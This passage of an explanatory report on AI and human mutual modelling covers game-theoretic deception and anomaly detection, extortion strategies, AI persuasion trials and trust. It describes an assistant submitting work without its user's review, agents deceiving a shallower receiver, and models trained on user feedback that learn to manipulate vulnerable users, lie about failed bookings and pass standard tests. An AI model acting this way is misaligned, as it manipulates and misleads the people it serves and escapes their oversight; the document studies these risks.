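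This argument defends the framework well, but its name less well. By the same standard, a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections would take part in mutual theory of mind, as long as the user had some idea of how it worked. The word "mutual" can also be misleading, because the two sides may adapt unevenly. Jill's students had to do all the adapting, while Zhang's agent revised its description of its partner several times per game. It seems more useful to know whether an AI system revises its model of the user, and whether the user can tell, than whether it has a theory of mind.

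### When the models don't match

*Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) presents three design fictions, invented stories that explore a technology's possible effects. They show in detail how a breakdown could occur, but they aren't evidence of what will happen.

In "Referral Roulette", an employee called Kelly wants help with an exception request so that a colleague can join a programme called First Market Leverage. Kelly expects to deal with a single human resources service, but several bots pass the request along, each with its own model of Kelly and incomplete information from the one before. When Kelly shortens the programme's name to "FML", a bot mistakes it for a type of leave. Kelly objects, but the bots approve short-term disability leave anyway, cut off Kelly's computer access and give Kelly 30 minutes to leave the building.

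Kelly recognised the mistake and gave clear feedback, but none of the bots revised its interpretation. Weisz and colleagues suggest that users should be able to ask what an AI has inferred about them and correct those inferences. They also think Kelly needed to know when one bot handed over to another, to see where the information was lost.

In "Aim High, Stuart", an AI assistant called AimHigh has a very good model of its user, a software engineer. Stuart asks it to finish some code while he sees a doctor, and it correctly predicts how he would have written it. It has a record that he likes to review its work first, but it submits the code without him because the deadline is that day. Stuart is relieved that the code was delivered on time, then afraid when he realises AimHigh finished it without him. His fear goes when he has an idea, and soon AimHigh is doing his work at more than a dozen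 companies. He finally accepts a job as a vice president of product management, which neither he nor AimHigh knows how to do, and the company's lawyers find him out.

AimHigh's model of Stuart was accurate about how he worked and even about his wish to review the code, so a chance to inspect and correct it wouldn't have saved him. His own model of AimHigh was faulty because he had seen it write software well and assumed that it could manage products too.

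## What can the party with the better model gain from the other?

A party that understands another can use that understanding to get a larger share of whatever they are dividing. The bots and assistants in those stories did harm without trying to take advantage of anyone. Researchers can study deliberate advantage-taking most easily in games, where they control what each player knows and can count the winnings. The player with the better model often wins more, but its advantage depends heavily on the rules, and the other player usually has some defence.

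### How many steps ahead people think

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) used people's choices in laboratory games to estimate how many levels deep they reason about each other's thinking.

In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A step-0 player picks at random, so these players average 50. A step-1 player assumes everyone else picks at random and chooses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A step-2 player expects a mixture of both. One who thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% are at step 1 expects an average of 40 and chooses about 27. Everyone in this model believes they are thinking further ahead than everyone else.

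If all the players were perfectly rational and knew this about each other, they would all pick 0. In experiments the average is usually between 20 and 35, though it moves towards 0 when the same group plays repeatedly.

Camerer and colleagues also made 60 separate estimates from other kinds of games. The median was 1.55 steps of reasoning, and the middle half ran from about 1 to 2.2, so they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new game. At that average, their model puts about 22% of people at step 0, 33% at step 1, 25% at step 2 and the rest higher. The number of steps varied with the players and the prize. In the number game, the estimate was 3.7 for game theorists and 1.0 for a group of chief executives, and in one version it roughly doubled when the prize was four times as large.

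These estimates are fitted to people's choices and don't show what anyone was thinking. For example, someone who picks 33 because it's their lucky number looks like a step-1 player.

Thinking further ahead isn't always better, either. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 loses to one who stops at 27. Knowing how far the others will reason helps more than being able to reason much further than they do.

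### Why the shallower player can't work out the deeper one

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which one player can model the other's beliefs but not vice versa. A sender and a receiver play 12 rounds. In each, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver some of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything.

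The receiver has a short list of the kinds of sender it might face. One kind makes random offers. The others want to keep as much as they can, but they don't think about what the receiver believes. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind it has met:

P(kind | offers) ∝ P(offers | kind) × P(kind).

The last term is the probability the receiver gave that kind of sender before the game. The receiver's list of possible senders doesn't include one that models the receiver's beliefs, so that probability starts at zero. Because the terms are multiplied, it stays at zero whatever offers the sender makes, and the receiver can never work out what kind of sender it faces.

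The receiver can't simply add the missing kind of sender to its list, because this sender's plan depends on how the receiver reasons. To predict the sender, the receiver would need a model of itself from the outside, including the prediction it was trying to make. A receiver that could do this would be a deeper reasoner, and a sender one level deeper still could fool it in the same way. Alon and colleagues describe this as a limit on all models of nested reasoning.

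The limit is strict for a program with a fixed list, but weaker for people. A friend's warning can lead someone to consider for the first time that a sales agent has a model of them. People can also suspect a trick without being able to say what it is, and the defence that Alon and colleagues propose is based on this idea.

### Creating a false belief and profiting from it

The receiver does well against the self-interested senders on its list. These senders open with offers near zero and raise them when refused, so the receiver keeps refusing until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, because its next offer will be random anyway, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets. The deeper sender can simulate all this, so it tries to pass for a random sender.

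Suppose the receiver initially thinks a random sender and a self-interested one are equally likely, and the deeper sender opens with 0.6. A random sender would do this one time in 11, since there are 11 possible offers. If the receiver thinks a self-interested sender would do it one time in 1,000, it now puts the odds that the sender is random at about 91 to 1.

The sender then offers 0.1 in each of the other 11 rounds. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because the self-interested senders on its list would have repeated the offer it accepted, while a random sender is as likely to produce this series of offers as any other. The receiver accepts every time and finishes with 1.7 units, while the sender keeps 10.3. With a truly random sender, the receiver would have expected each of them to get about 6 units.

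These numbers are invented, but the simulated senders behaved in much the same way. They opened with generous offers, then cut them sharply, and kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the smallest share they were willing to keep. Once the receiver had the wrong idea about them, they earned back many times what they gave up in the opening offer.

### Noticing that something is wrong

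A person who received 11 offers of 0.1 in a row would probably get suspicious, even without knowing the sender's intentions. Alon and colleagues turned this suspicion into a procedure for *anomaly detection*, which means looking for unexpected behaviour.

For each kind of sender on its list, the receiver simulates many games and checks whether the real offers look like the simulated ones. It can do this with a file-compression program, which shrinks a repetitive series much more than a varied one. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect from that kind of sender. If either check fails, it crosses that kind off the list for the rest of the game. Once the list is empty, it concludes that it can't model the sender and refuses every remaining offer, so neither side gets anything more.

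This works mainly as a threat, because the deeper sender can simulate the detector too and knows that a long run of tiny offers will end the game. It therefore has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. With one pair of settings for the two checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In the invented example, where the sender earned about six times as much as the receiver, a 40% reduction would still leave it earning about 3.6 times as much.

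The ratio can also improve while the receiver earns less. Against one of the deeper senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no detector. The other deeper sender required at least half of the money for itself and would deal with the receiver only when the checks were lenient. Strict checks also raised false alarms against random senders, so the receiver refused money it could have had. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive detector to paranoia, in which a person takes harmless behaviour for a plot. No single pair of settings was best against every sender.

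The sender's ability to learn the detector is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to game it. In these simulations the sender knew exactly how the detector worked, which makes the 40% reduction more impressive. A real opponent might know less, but the receiver also knew precisely how each ordinary sender would behave, which people often don't. The researchers suggest that a similar check could flag an LLM that is trying to manipulate its user, but they didn't test this. Users who don't know how an honest assistant would behave may struggle to notice that theirs is behaving oddly.

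### When the bluffer is the shallower one

A player can reason deeply enough to deceive one opponent and still be easy for another to exploit. In a second game from the same paper, one player's gains are the other's losses. The second player chooses left, middle or right. Either left or middle loses that player 4 points and the other of those two loses nothing, but only the first player knows which is which. The first player's moves give a clue, because one move is natural when left loses points and the other is natural when middle does.

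When a bluffing first player makes the misleading move, a shallow opponent picks the option that loses 4 points. An opponent who reasons one level deeper expects the bluff and picks the option that wins 2 points against a bluffer but loses 2 against an honest player. The bluffer can't conceive of an opponent who expects the bluff, so it attributes its losses to chance and keeps bluffing. When the researchers gave the bluffer the anomaly detector, it noticed that its opponent's choices were strange and switched to honest play, and both players then scored zero.

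### Extortion without deception

A player can also take an unfair share without hiding anything. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both score 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when the game repeats indefinitely, one player can force a fixed relationship between the two average scores, whatever the other does. For example, a player X can ensure that

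X's score − 1 = 3 × (Y's score − 1).

Both players get at least the 1 point they would score by always defecting, and X's gain above that is three times Y's. X only needs to remember the last round to enforce this. For example, X can cooperate with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in that round, 1/2 if only X did, 7/26 if only Y did, and 0 if neither did.

Y's best reply is to cooperate every time. X then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so Y scores 1.91 and X scores 3.73. Y would score 3 if both always cooperated, but only 1 by always defecting. A player who only adjusts their play to raise their own score will therefore tend to cooperate more, and each point they gain gives X three more. Press and Dyson didn't prove that such a player always ends up cooperating fully, but it happened in every simulation they ran.

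However, X can't demand too much. As X raises the factor above 3, Y's best possible score falls towards 1, and Y has less and less reason to cooperate.

If Y realises that X chose this strategy and could choose another, however, Y can refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms. If both fall back to 1 point, Y loses 0.91 and X loses 2.73, so X has more reason to back down. The game is then much like the ultimatum game, in which X proposes a split and Y accepts or refuses it. But refusing helps only if X is paying attention. If X has fixed the strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", Y can only lose by resisting. A customer dealing with software whose terms are fixed may be in a similar position, because one customer's refusal won't change the terms, although thousands of refusals might.

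For this to work, X needs to know only that Y will adjust to get a better score. Press and Dyson proved that if X remembers only the last round, a Y who remembers a thousand rounds does no better than some Y who remembers one. Their result holds only when the same game repeats unchanged, so it doesn't apply to a sales agent that remembers which arguments worked on a customer and moves on to new products.

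If both players know about these strategies, they can do much better. Each can set the other's score anywhere from 1 to 3, but not their own. In a discussion on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press explains that they could agree to give each other 3 and to lower the score of either player who breaks the agreement. In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak add that two extortioners who meet gain nothing from each other. So a strategy that beats an unsuspecting opponent can stop giving an advantage once others copy it.

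### How people respond to extortion

People don't always give in to extortion. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played against programs that were either extortionate or generous. The participants were first-year biology students who played 60 rounds for real money without being told what kind of opponent they had, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data.

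The extortionate programs outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because the students refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing cost the students money and cost the programs even more. This was much the same defence as that of Alon's receiver, and the students' concern for fairness made their threat to withhold cooperation believable.

This defence can fail when the extortioner cares more about winning than about the total. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paid a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Extortioners then held out against their partners' resistance, and the partners gave in. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people tried to extort each other but succeeded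 only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

### Steering people's choices

The extortion strategies came from algebra, but in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI systems to find weaknesses in how people choose. They first trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained a second AI system, the adversary, to steer that network towards a goal. This training needed far more practice than real people could have provided. They tested the trained adversary on new participants.

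In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a small reward. Over 100 rounds, the adversary tried to make people prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulations show that the adversary put rewards on the favoured square when people were likely to pick it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were likely to miss them.

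An accurate model of people was important here, because an adversary trained to exploit one kind of learner was less effective against another. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm. It steered that algorithm to the favoured square 73% of the time, but steered their simulated people there only 58% of the time.

The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary changed only the order of the shapes, and this raised the average number of mistakes over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 among 139 participants. The increase was small, but the adversary had no access to any participant's responses and relied entirely on general tendencies, such as people making more mistakes late in the task.

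In the third task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the AI system. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the system decided how much to pay back. One system, which played with 209 people, was trained to earn as much as it could. It paid back a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and paid nothing in the last round. Alon's sender used a similar trick, but this system learned it from data, without explicit reasoning about beliefs. It earned significantly more than a system that repaid at random.

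The researchers trained another system in the same way, but with the goal of making the two sides' earnings as equal as possible. Among the 155 people who played with it, the gap in earnings was smaller than with the profit-seeking system or the random one. So the same model of people's behaviour could make the outcome more or less fair, depending on the goal the system's designers set.

The results are good evidence that a modest model of people can be enough to steer them in a narrow task. The network that predicted people had at most ten units, far fewer than any LLM has. But the participants were playing for cents, and the adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events. Few AI systems have that much control in everyday life. The participants also had little chance to learn how the system worked or to go elsewhere.

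### How much extra depth is worth

Simulations suggest that the gains from extra levels of reasoning about other minds shrink quickly, which would limit an AI system's advantage over people who think one or two steps ahead. In *How Much Does it Help to Know What She Knows you Know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had agents that reasoned at different levels play four competitive games, and the gains diminished beyond the second level. They later found the same pattern in a more realistic trading game, described in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (2014). Agents that considered what other traders wanted or believed made better offers than agents that didn't. Agents at the second level, which also considered the competing offers that others might make, did better still, but further levels added less.

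These were simple agents in games the researchers had designed, so other games might reward more depth. The model used by Camerer and colleagues also gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. In that model, very few people think many steps ahead, so a player who thinks ten steps ahead has almost the same beliefs about everyone else as one who thinks nine, and makes almost the same choices.

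A system may therefore need to think only a step or two further than its user to get most of the advantage. Current LLMs can probably do this, given how well GPT-5 adapted to opponents who reasoned to different depths in Sohail and colleagues' experiment. After that, the system would probably gain more from knowing the individual user better than from reasoning more deeply about users in general.

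### When better modelling helps both sides

What the party with the better model can gain depends most on how far the two sides' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, any advantage from a better model comes at the other side's expense. If the players want the same thing, neither can gain at the other's expense, and Alon and colleagues note that a player who influences its partner's beliefs then usually does so by revealing useful information. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, give the example of a chess tutor that models a student's play to point out weaknesses. An opponent could use the same model to win. Albrecht and Stone also consider such models essential for working with a partner when the two have no agreed way to coordinate or communicate.

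In most dealings between customers and a company's AI system, both sides want the sale to happen but disagree about the price. The outcome depends a good deal on whether the customer can walk away, and on whether losing the sale would cost the company enough to make it change its behaviour. Someone who needs a loan today can't credibly refuse for long, however well they understand the system offering it, and even an AI agent bargaining for them would have little leverage.

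The length of the relationship and what the stronger side is trying to maximise also matter. The profit-seeking system in the trust task had no reason to repay anything in the last round, and a fraudster who wants a single payment has no reason to give anything back either. A business that depends on regular customers has more reason to be generous, unless it judges itself by how much more it gets than they do, as the players who competed for a bonus did.

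The weaker side must also be able to see what it is getting. Alon's receiver knew its earnings after every round and could compare them with what it expected. In the bluffing game, the players learned their scores only at the end, so the detector had to rely on the opponent's behaviour alone. A customer who pays a personalised price and never learns what anyone else paid cannot make such a comparison.

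## Does knowing more about a person give an AI more influence over them?

In most trials so far, having more information about a person has given an AI little extra influence over their opinions. Making more factual claims, true or false, has usually made a bigger difference. The evidence is more mixed for personal decisions such as where to invest, and nobody has tested a system with years of information about its user.

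These trials are a better guide to chatbots than Dezfouli's experiments are, because a chatbot can usually influence people only through what it says.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Ordinary persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

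An AI can use the same knowledge about a person to give them relevant reasons or to exploit their vulnerability. Suppose an insurance company's assistant knows that a customer has just had a baby. It can point out that someone now depends on the customer's income, which is a good reason to consider life insurance. Or it can wait to mention a policy until three in the morning, when it has learned that the customer is tired and anxious.

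Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A person may recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. If these philosophers are right, telling users what a system is doing wouldn't always stop the manipulation.

Most trials measure how much the AI influenced people, not how it did so. Good arguments may produce a larger effect than an attempt at manipulation that mostly failed.

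### Debating with and without personal data

Early results suggested that personal data made AI a good deal more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people, in which messages that ChatGPT matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms live for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

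Participants had 81% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with this data than when it was a human without it, meaning that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. But this comparison changes both the opponent and the data, so it can't show what the data added.

Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* in September after finding a calculation error. In the corrected results, the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

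### Facts moved people more

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study that could detect smaller effects. In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers gave the LLMs personal data in several ways. The simplest was to put the person's starting opinion and reasons for it in the LLM's instructions. They also trained models on this information and nine other facts, such as age and political party. On average, personal data added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. In a later version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect without personal data at 8.5 points, so the data made the models about 5% more persuasive.

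Telling an LLM to use facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation over only a few strategies, so the exact figure is uncertain.

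The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and the study's conversations averaged nine minutes. Hardly anyone could check claims that fast. Nearly everyone has this weakness in how they decide, so a system can exploit it without knowing anything about the person.

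Predicting what tends to persuade people in general did help, though details about the particular person added little. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the LLM drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

A small average effect doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. If personal data moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43 points. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened.

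### Why the trials disagree

Until recently, there was little evidence on this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly tested personalisation. Trials in 2026 have added more evidence, but their results conflict.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The stocks were about equally good, and the researchers chose in advance which ranking the AI would recommend, regardless of the participant's views. For half of the participants, the AI tailored the emphasis of its arguments to their demographics and values, but kept the evidence and recommendation the same. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

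Those participants felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect. The researchers separately tested matching the AI's manner of speaking to the participant's personality, and this did not reliably change rankings.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that an AI assistant was less persuasive when it explained its arguments through a person's job, studies or hobbies. The 407 participants read expert advice about a budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis also made the assistant less persuasive, though using both together brought its persuasiveness back up. The version with neither was the most persuasive. In every version, most people who had first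 approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

The two studies' results may differ because the assistants used different kinds of knowledge about participants. Someone's values can affect which stock suits them, so an argument that appeals to those values gives them a reason to choose it. But comparing a flood barrier to a hospital ward gives a nurse no new information about whether to fund the barrier. The assistant also said each time that it was using the participant's background, which may have seemed forced.

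An AI system that misreads its user could be less persuasive than one that doesn't try to read them. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one. Digital twins' poor record at telling individuals apart suggests that misreadings are common.

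Some of the disagreement also comes from weak comparisons. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received no personalised answers, and there was no significant difference between personalised and non-personalised answers. Personalisation may add little when the general argument is already good.

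### Persuasion that users don't notice

An AI that has to hide its aim may also have to give up its most persuasive methods. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant, such as web search and voice, for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Participants who already used AI could give it a summary of their preferences written by their old assistant. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot after four weeks of ordinary use.

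For eight weeks, one version of a chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

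The stealth version had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings weren't persuaded more. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

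Covert persuasion worked better when users were already discussing the subject. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view of it to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This setting is closer to that of a shopping assistant, whose users come to talk about what to buy.

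In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer shoppers towards sponsored products. When it concealed this aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored product. When the researchers labelled the products and told participants that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% did. Some people would have chosen those products anyway, so neither figure measures persuasion alone. But disclosure didn't cancel the effect, and hiding the aim seems to have made the chatbot less effective.

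A chatbot can be open about its aim while hiding what it knows about the listener. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. In half of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size, and used these to guess their state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

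The difference is large, but the study was very small. The conversations in which the chatbot had the data also differed in other ways. In those, it was told to infer the person's state, and it asked fewer questions. It may have been more persuasive because it sounded more definite, whether or not its inferences were correct. The study could have tested this by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate.

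### Training on users' approval

An AI system can also learn, without anyone asking it to, whom it can influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small LLMs to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In each round, they trained the model on its best- and worst-rated replies, then collected new ratings for the updated model.

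In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. Background descriptions presented some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged their urges. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so other cues were enough.

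Such a model is hard to detect. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When the researchers used another LLM to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

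The users were LLMs, and the researchers had given them the weakness that the model exploited. The study therefore shows that a model trained this way can find vulnerable people, but it doesn't measure how many there are or how much the model would harm them. The models are also old. However, Williams and colleagues cite related evidence from real people. In a 2024 study, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could make models better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right.

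*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises several later studies of how flattery affects users. Cheng and colleagues found that LLMs gave more flattering personal advice than people did, and that such advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer contact with flattering AI could make people less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

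An AI system needs very little information about a person to flatter them. To take the user's side in every quarrel, a chatbot only needs the user's position, which the user usually states. Always siding with the user may still give the chatbot influence over relationships that only one person has described to it.

### Memory and long relationships

Akbulut and colleagues also ran one of the few trials of chatbot memory. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had access to the earlier conversations, another to the participant's answers to a long survey, and a third only to that day's conversation.

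Over the week, people felt closer to all three, found them more competent and useful, and became more willing to take their advice. Neither memory nor the survey made people feel closer or rely more on bad suggestions. Repeated contact therefore seems to have mattered more than personal knowledge. However, the trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the study.

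After the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised versions. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. But the version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its different instructions may explain the result instead. Over the week, the rate at which people revealed personal details also rose faster in the group with the memory version. If this finding holds up, memory could help a system learn more about its users before it gives the system more influence.

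It's hard to say what would happen over years. The effects of single conversations fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up. In one of Hackenburg's experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. A daily assistant could renew an effect before it faded, but the trial by Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the stealth effect built up over eight weeks.

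That trial tested a political subject that most users rarely raised. Someone who asks an assistant about their marriage every evening gives it far more chances to influence them, and over time it could learn which of its suggestions they followed. Most of the trials here gave the AI a few facts about a person or their questionnaire answers, not a record of what had persuaded them before. The trials are good evidence that such facts add little to political persuasion, but much weaker evidence about the long-term agents that worry Horvitz and West.

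## Can people reasonably trust a system that reads them better than they read it?

People can reasonably trust such a system for some purposes, but feeling understood by it is a poor reason to do so. A person who is attentive and kind to us is often worth trusting. An AI system can show attention and kindness whether or not its advice is good, so people need other reasons to trust it.

### Trust and reliance

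The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone is different from merely relying on them. *Trust*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that she thought trust can be betrayed because it is reliance on someone's goodwill. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed, because they had relied only on his habits.

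The example also shows that trust is different from prediction. Kant's neighbours could predict him very well without trusting him, and people trust friends whose next words they can't guess. So predicting AI systems poorly doesn't settle whether people can trust them. But *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust requires goodwill, AI systems don't seem to be the kind of thing people can trust.

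The political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a less demanding standard for trust, which he called "encapsulated interest". In a 2002 passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he writes that we trust people because we think they value their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions could meet this standard, since it wants its customers to renew.

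The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account because someone can value a relationship for a bad reason. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He looks after the interests they can see while ignoring one they can't. Similarly, a companion app might keep its users with kind replies while discouraging them from seeing friends. The problem is serious when one side understands the other better, because that side can work out which of the other's interests it can safely neglect.

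Katherine Hawley's account of trust depends on commitments instead of motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a friend who usually brings too much lunch and shares it. I may rely on the friend's habit, but I can feel betrayed when the friend brings none only if the friend had committed to bringing lunch. On this view, people could trust a company to keep its public promises about how its model behaves, whatever the model itself is like.

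The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that the usual goal of increasing trust is a mistake. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". For AI, this means that users should trust the systems that deserve it and refuse the others, which requires being able to tell which are which.

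### Why signs of trustworthiness might stop working

People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they judge it by signs, such as whether someone has a steady manner or remembers what they were told. The argument against trusting a system that reads people well is that it can use its model of someone to produce the signs that work on that person, whether or not it deserves trust. Once undeserving systems can produce a sign as easily as deserving ones, people can no longer use that sign to tell them apart.

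*Signalling theory*, which economists and biologists use to study honest and dishonest communication, explains when a sign of trustworthiness is reliable. Trustworthy and untrustworthy people both want to be trusted, so a sign distinguishes them only if untrustworthy people would lose by giving it. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann give the example of a used-car dealer who knows his cars are bad and so can't afford to offer a three-year guarantee.

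In their model, some traders expect to deal with the same customer again and others don't. Suppose that a trader earns nothing without the customer's trust, 10 by cheating once, and 4 from each honest deal. A trader who always has an 80% chance of another deal can expect 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 from staying honest. One who is about to leave town will take the 10. If it costs 15 to send a signal that wins the customer's trust, the first trader gains 5 by sending it and the second loses 5. In general, the signal separates them if its cost *c* satisfies

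T − P < *c* < R / (1 − δ) − P,

where T is the payoff from cheating, P the payoff without trust, R the payoff from each honest deal and δ the long-term trader's chance of another deal.

An LLM can produce a kind sentence very easily, and just as easily when the advice that follows is bad. By this standard, a kind sentence shouldn't count as evidence of trustworthiness.

### Do people go by such signs?

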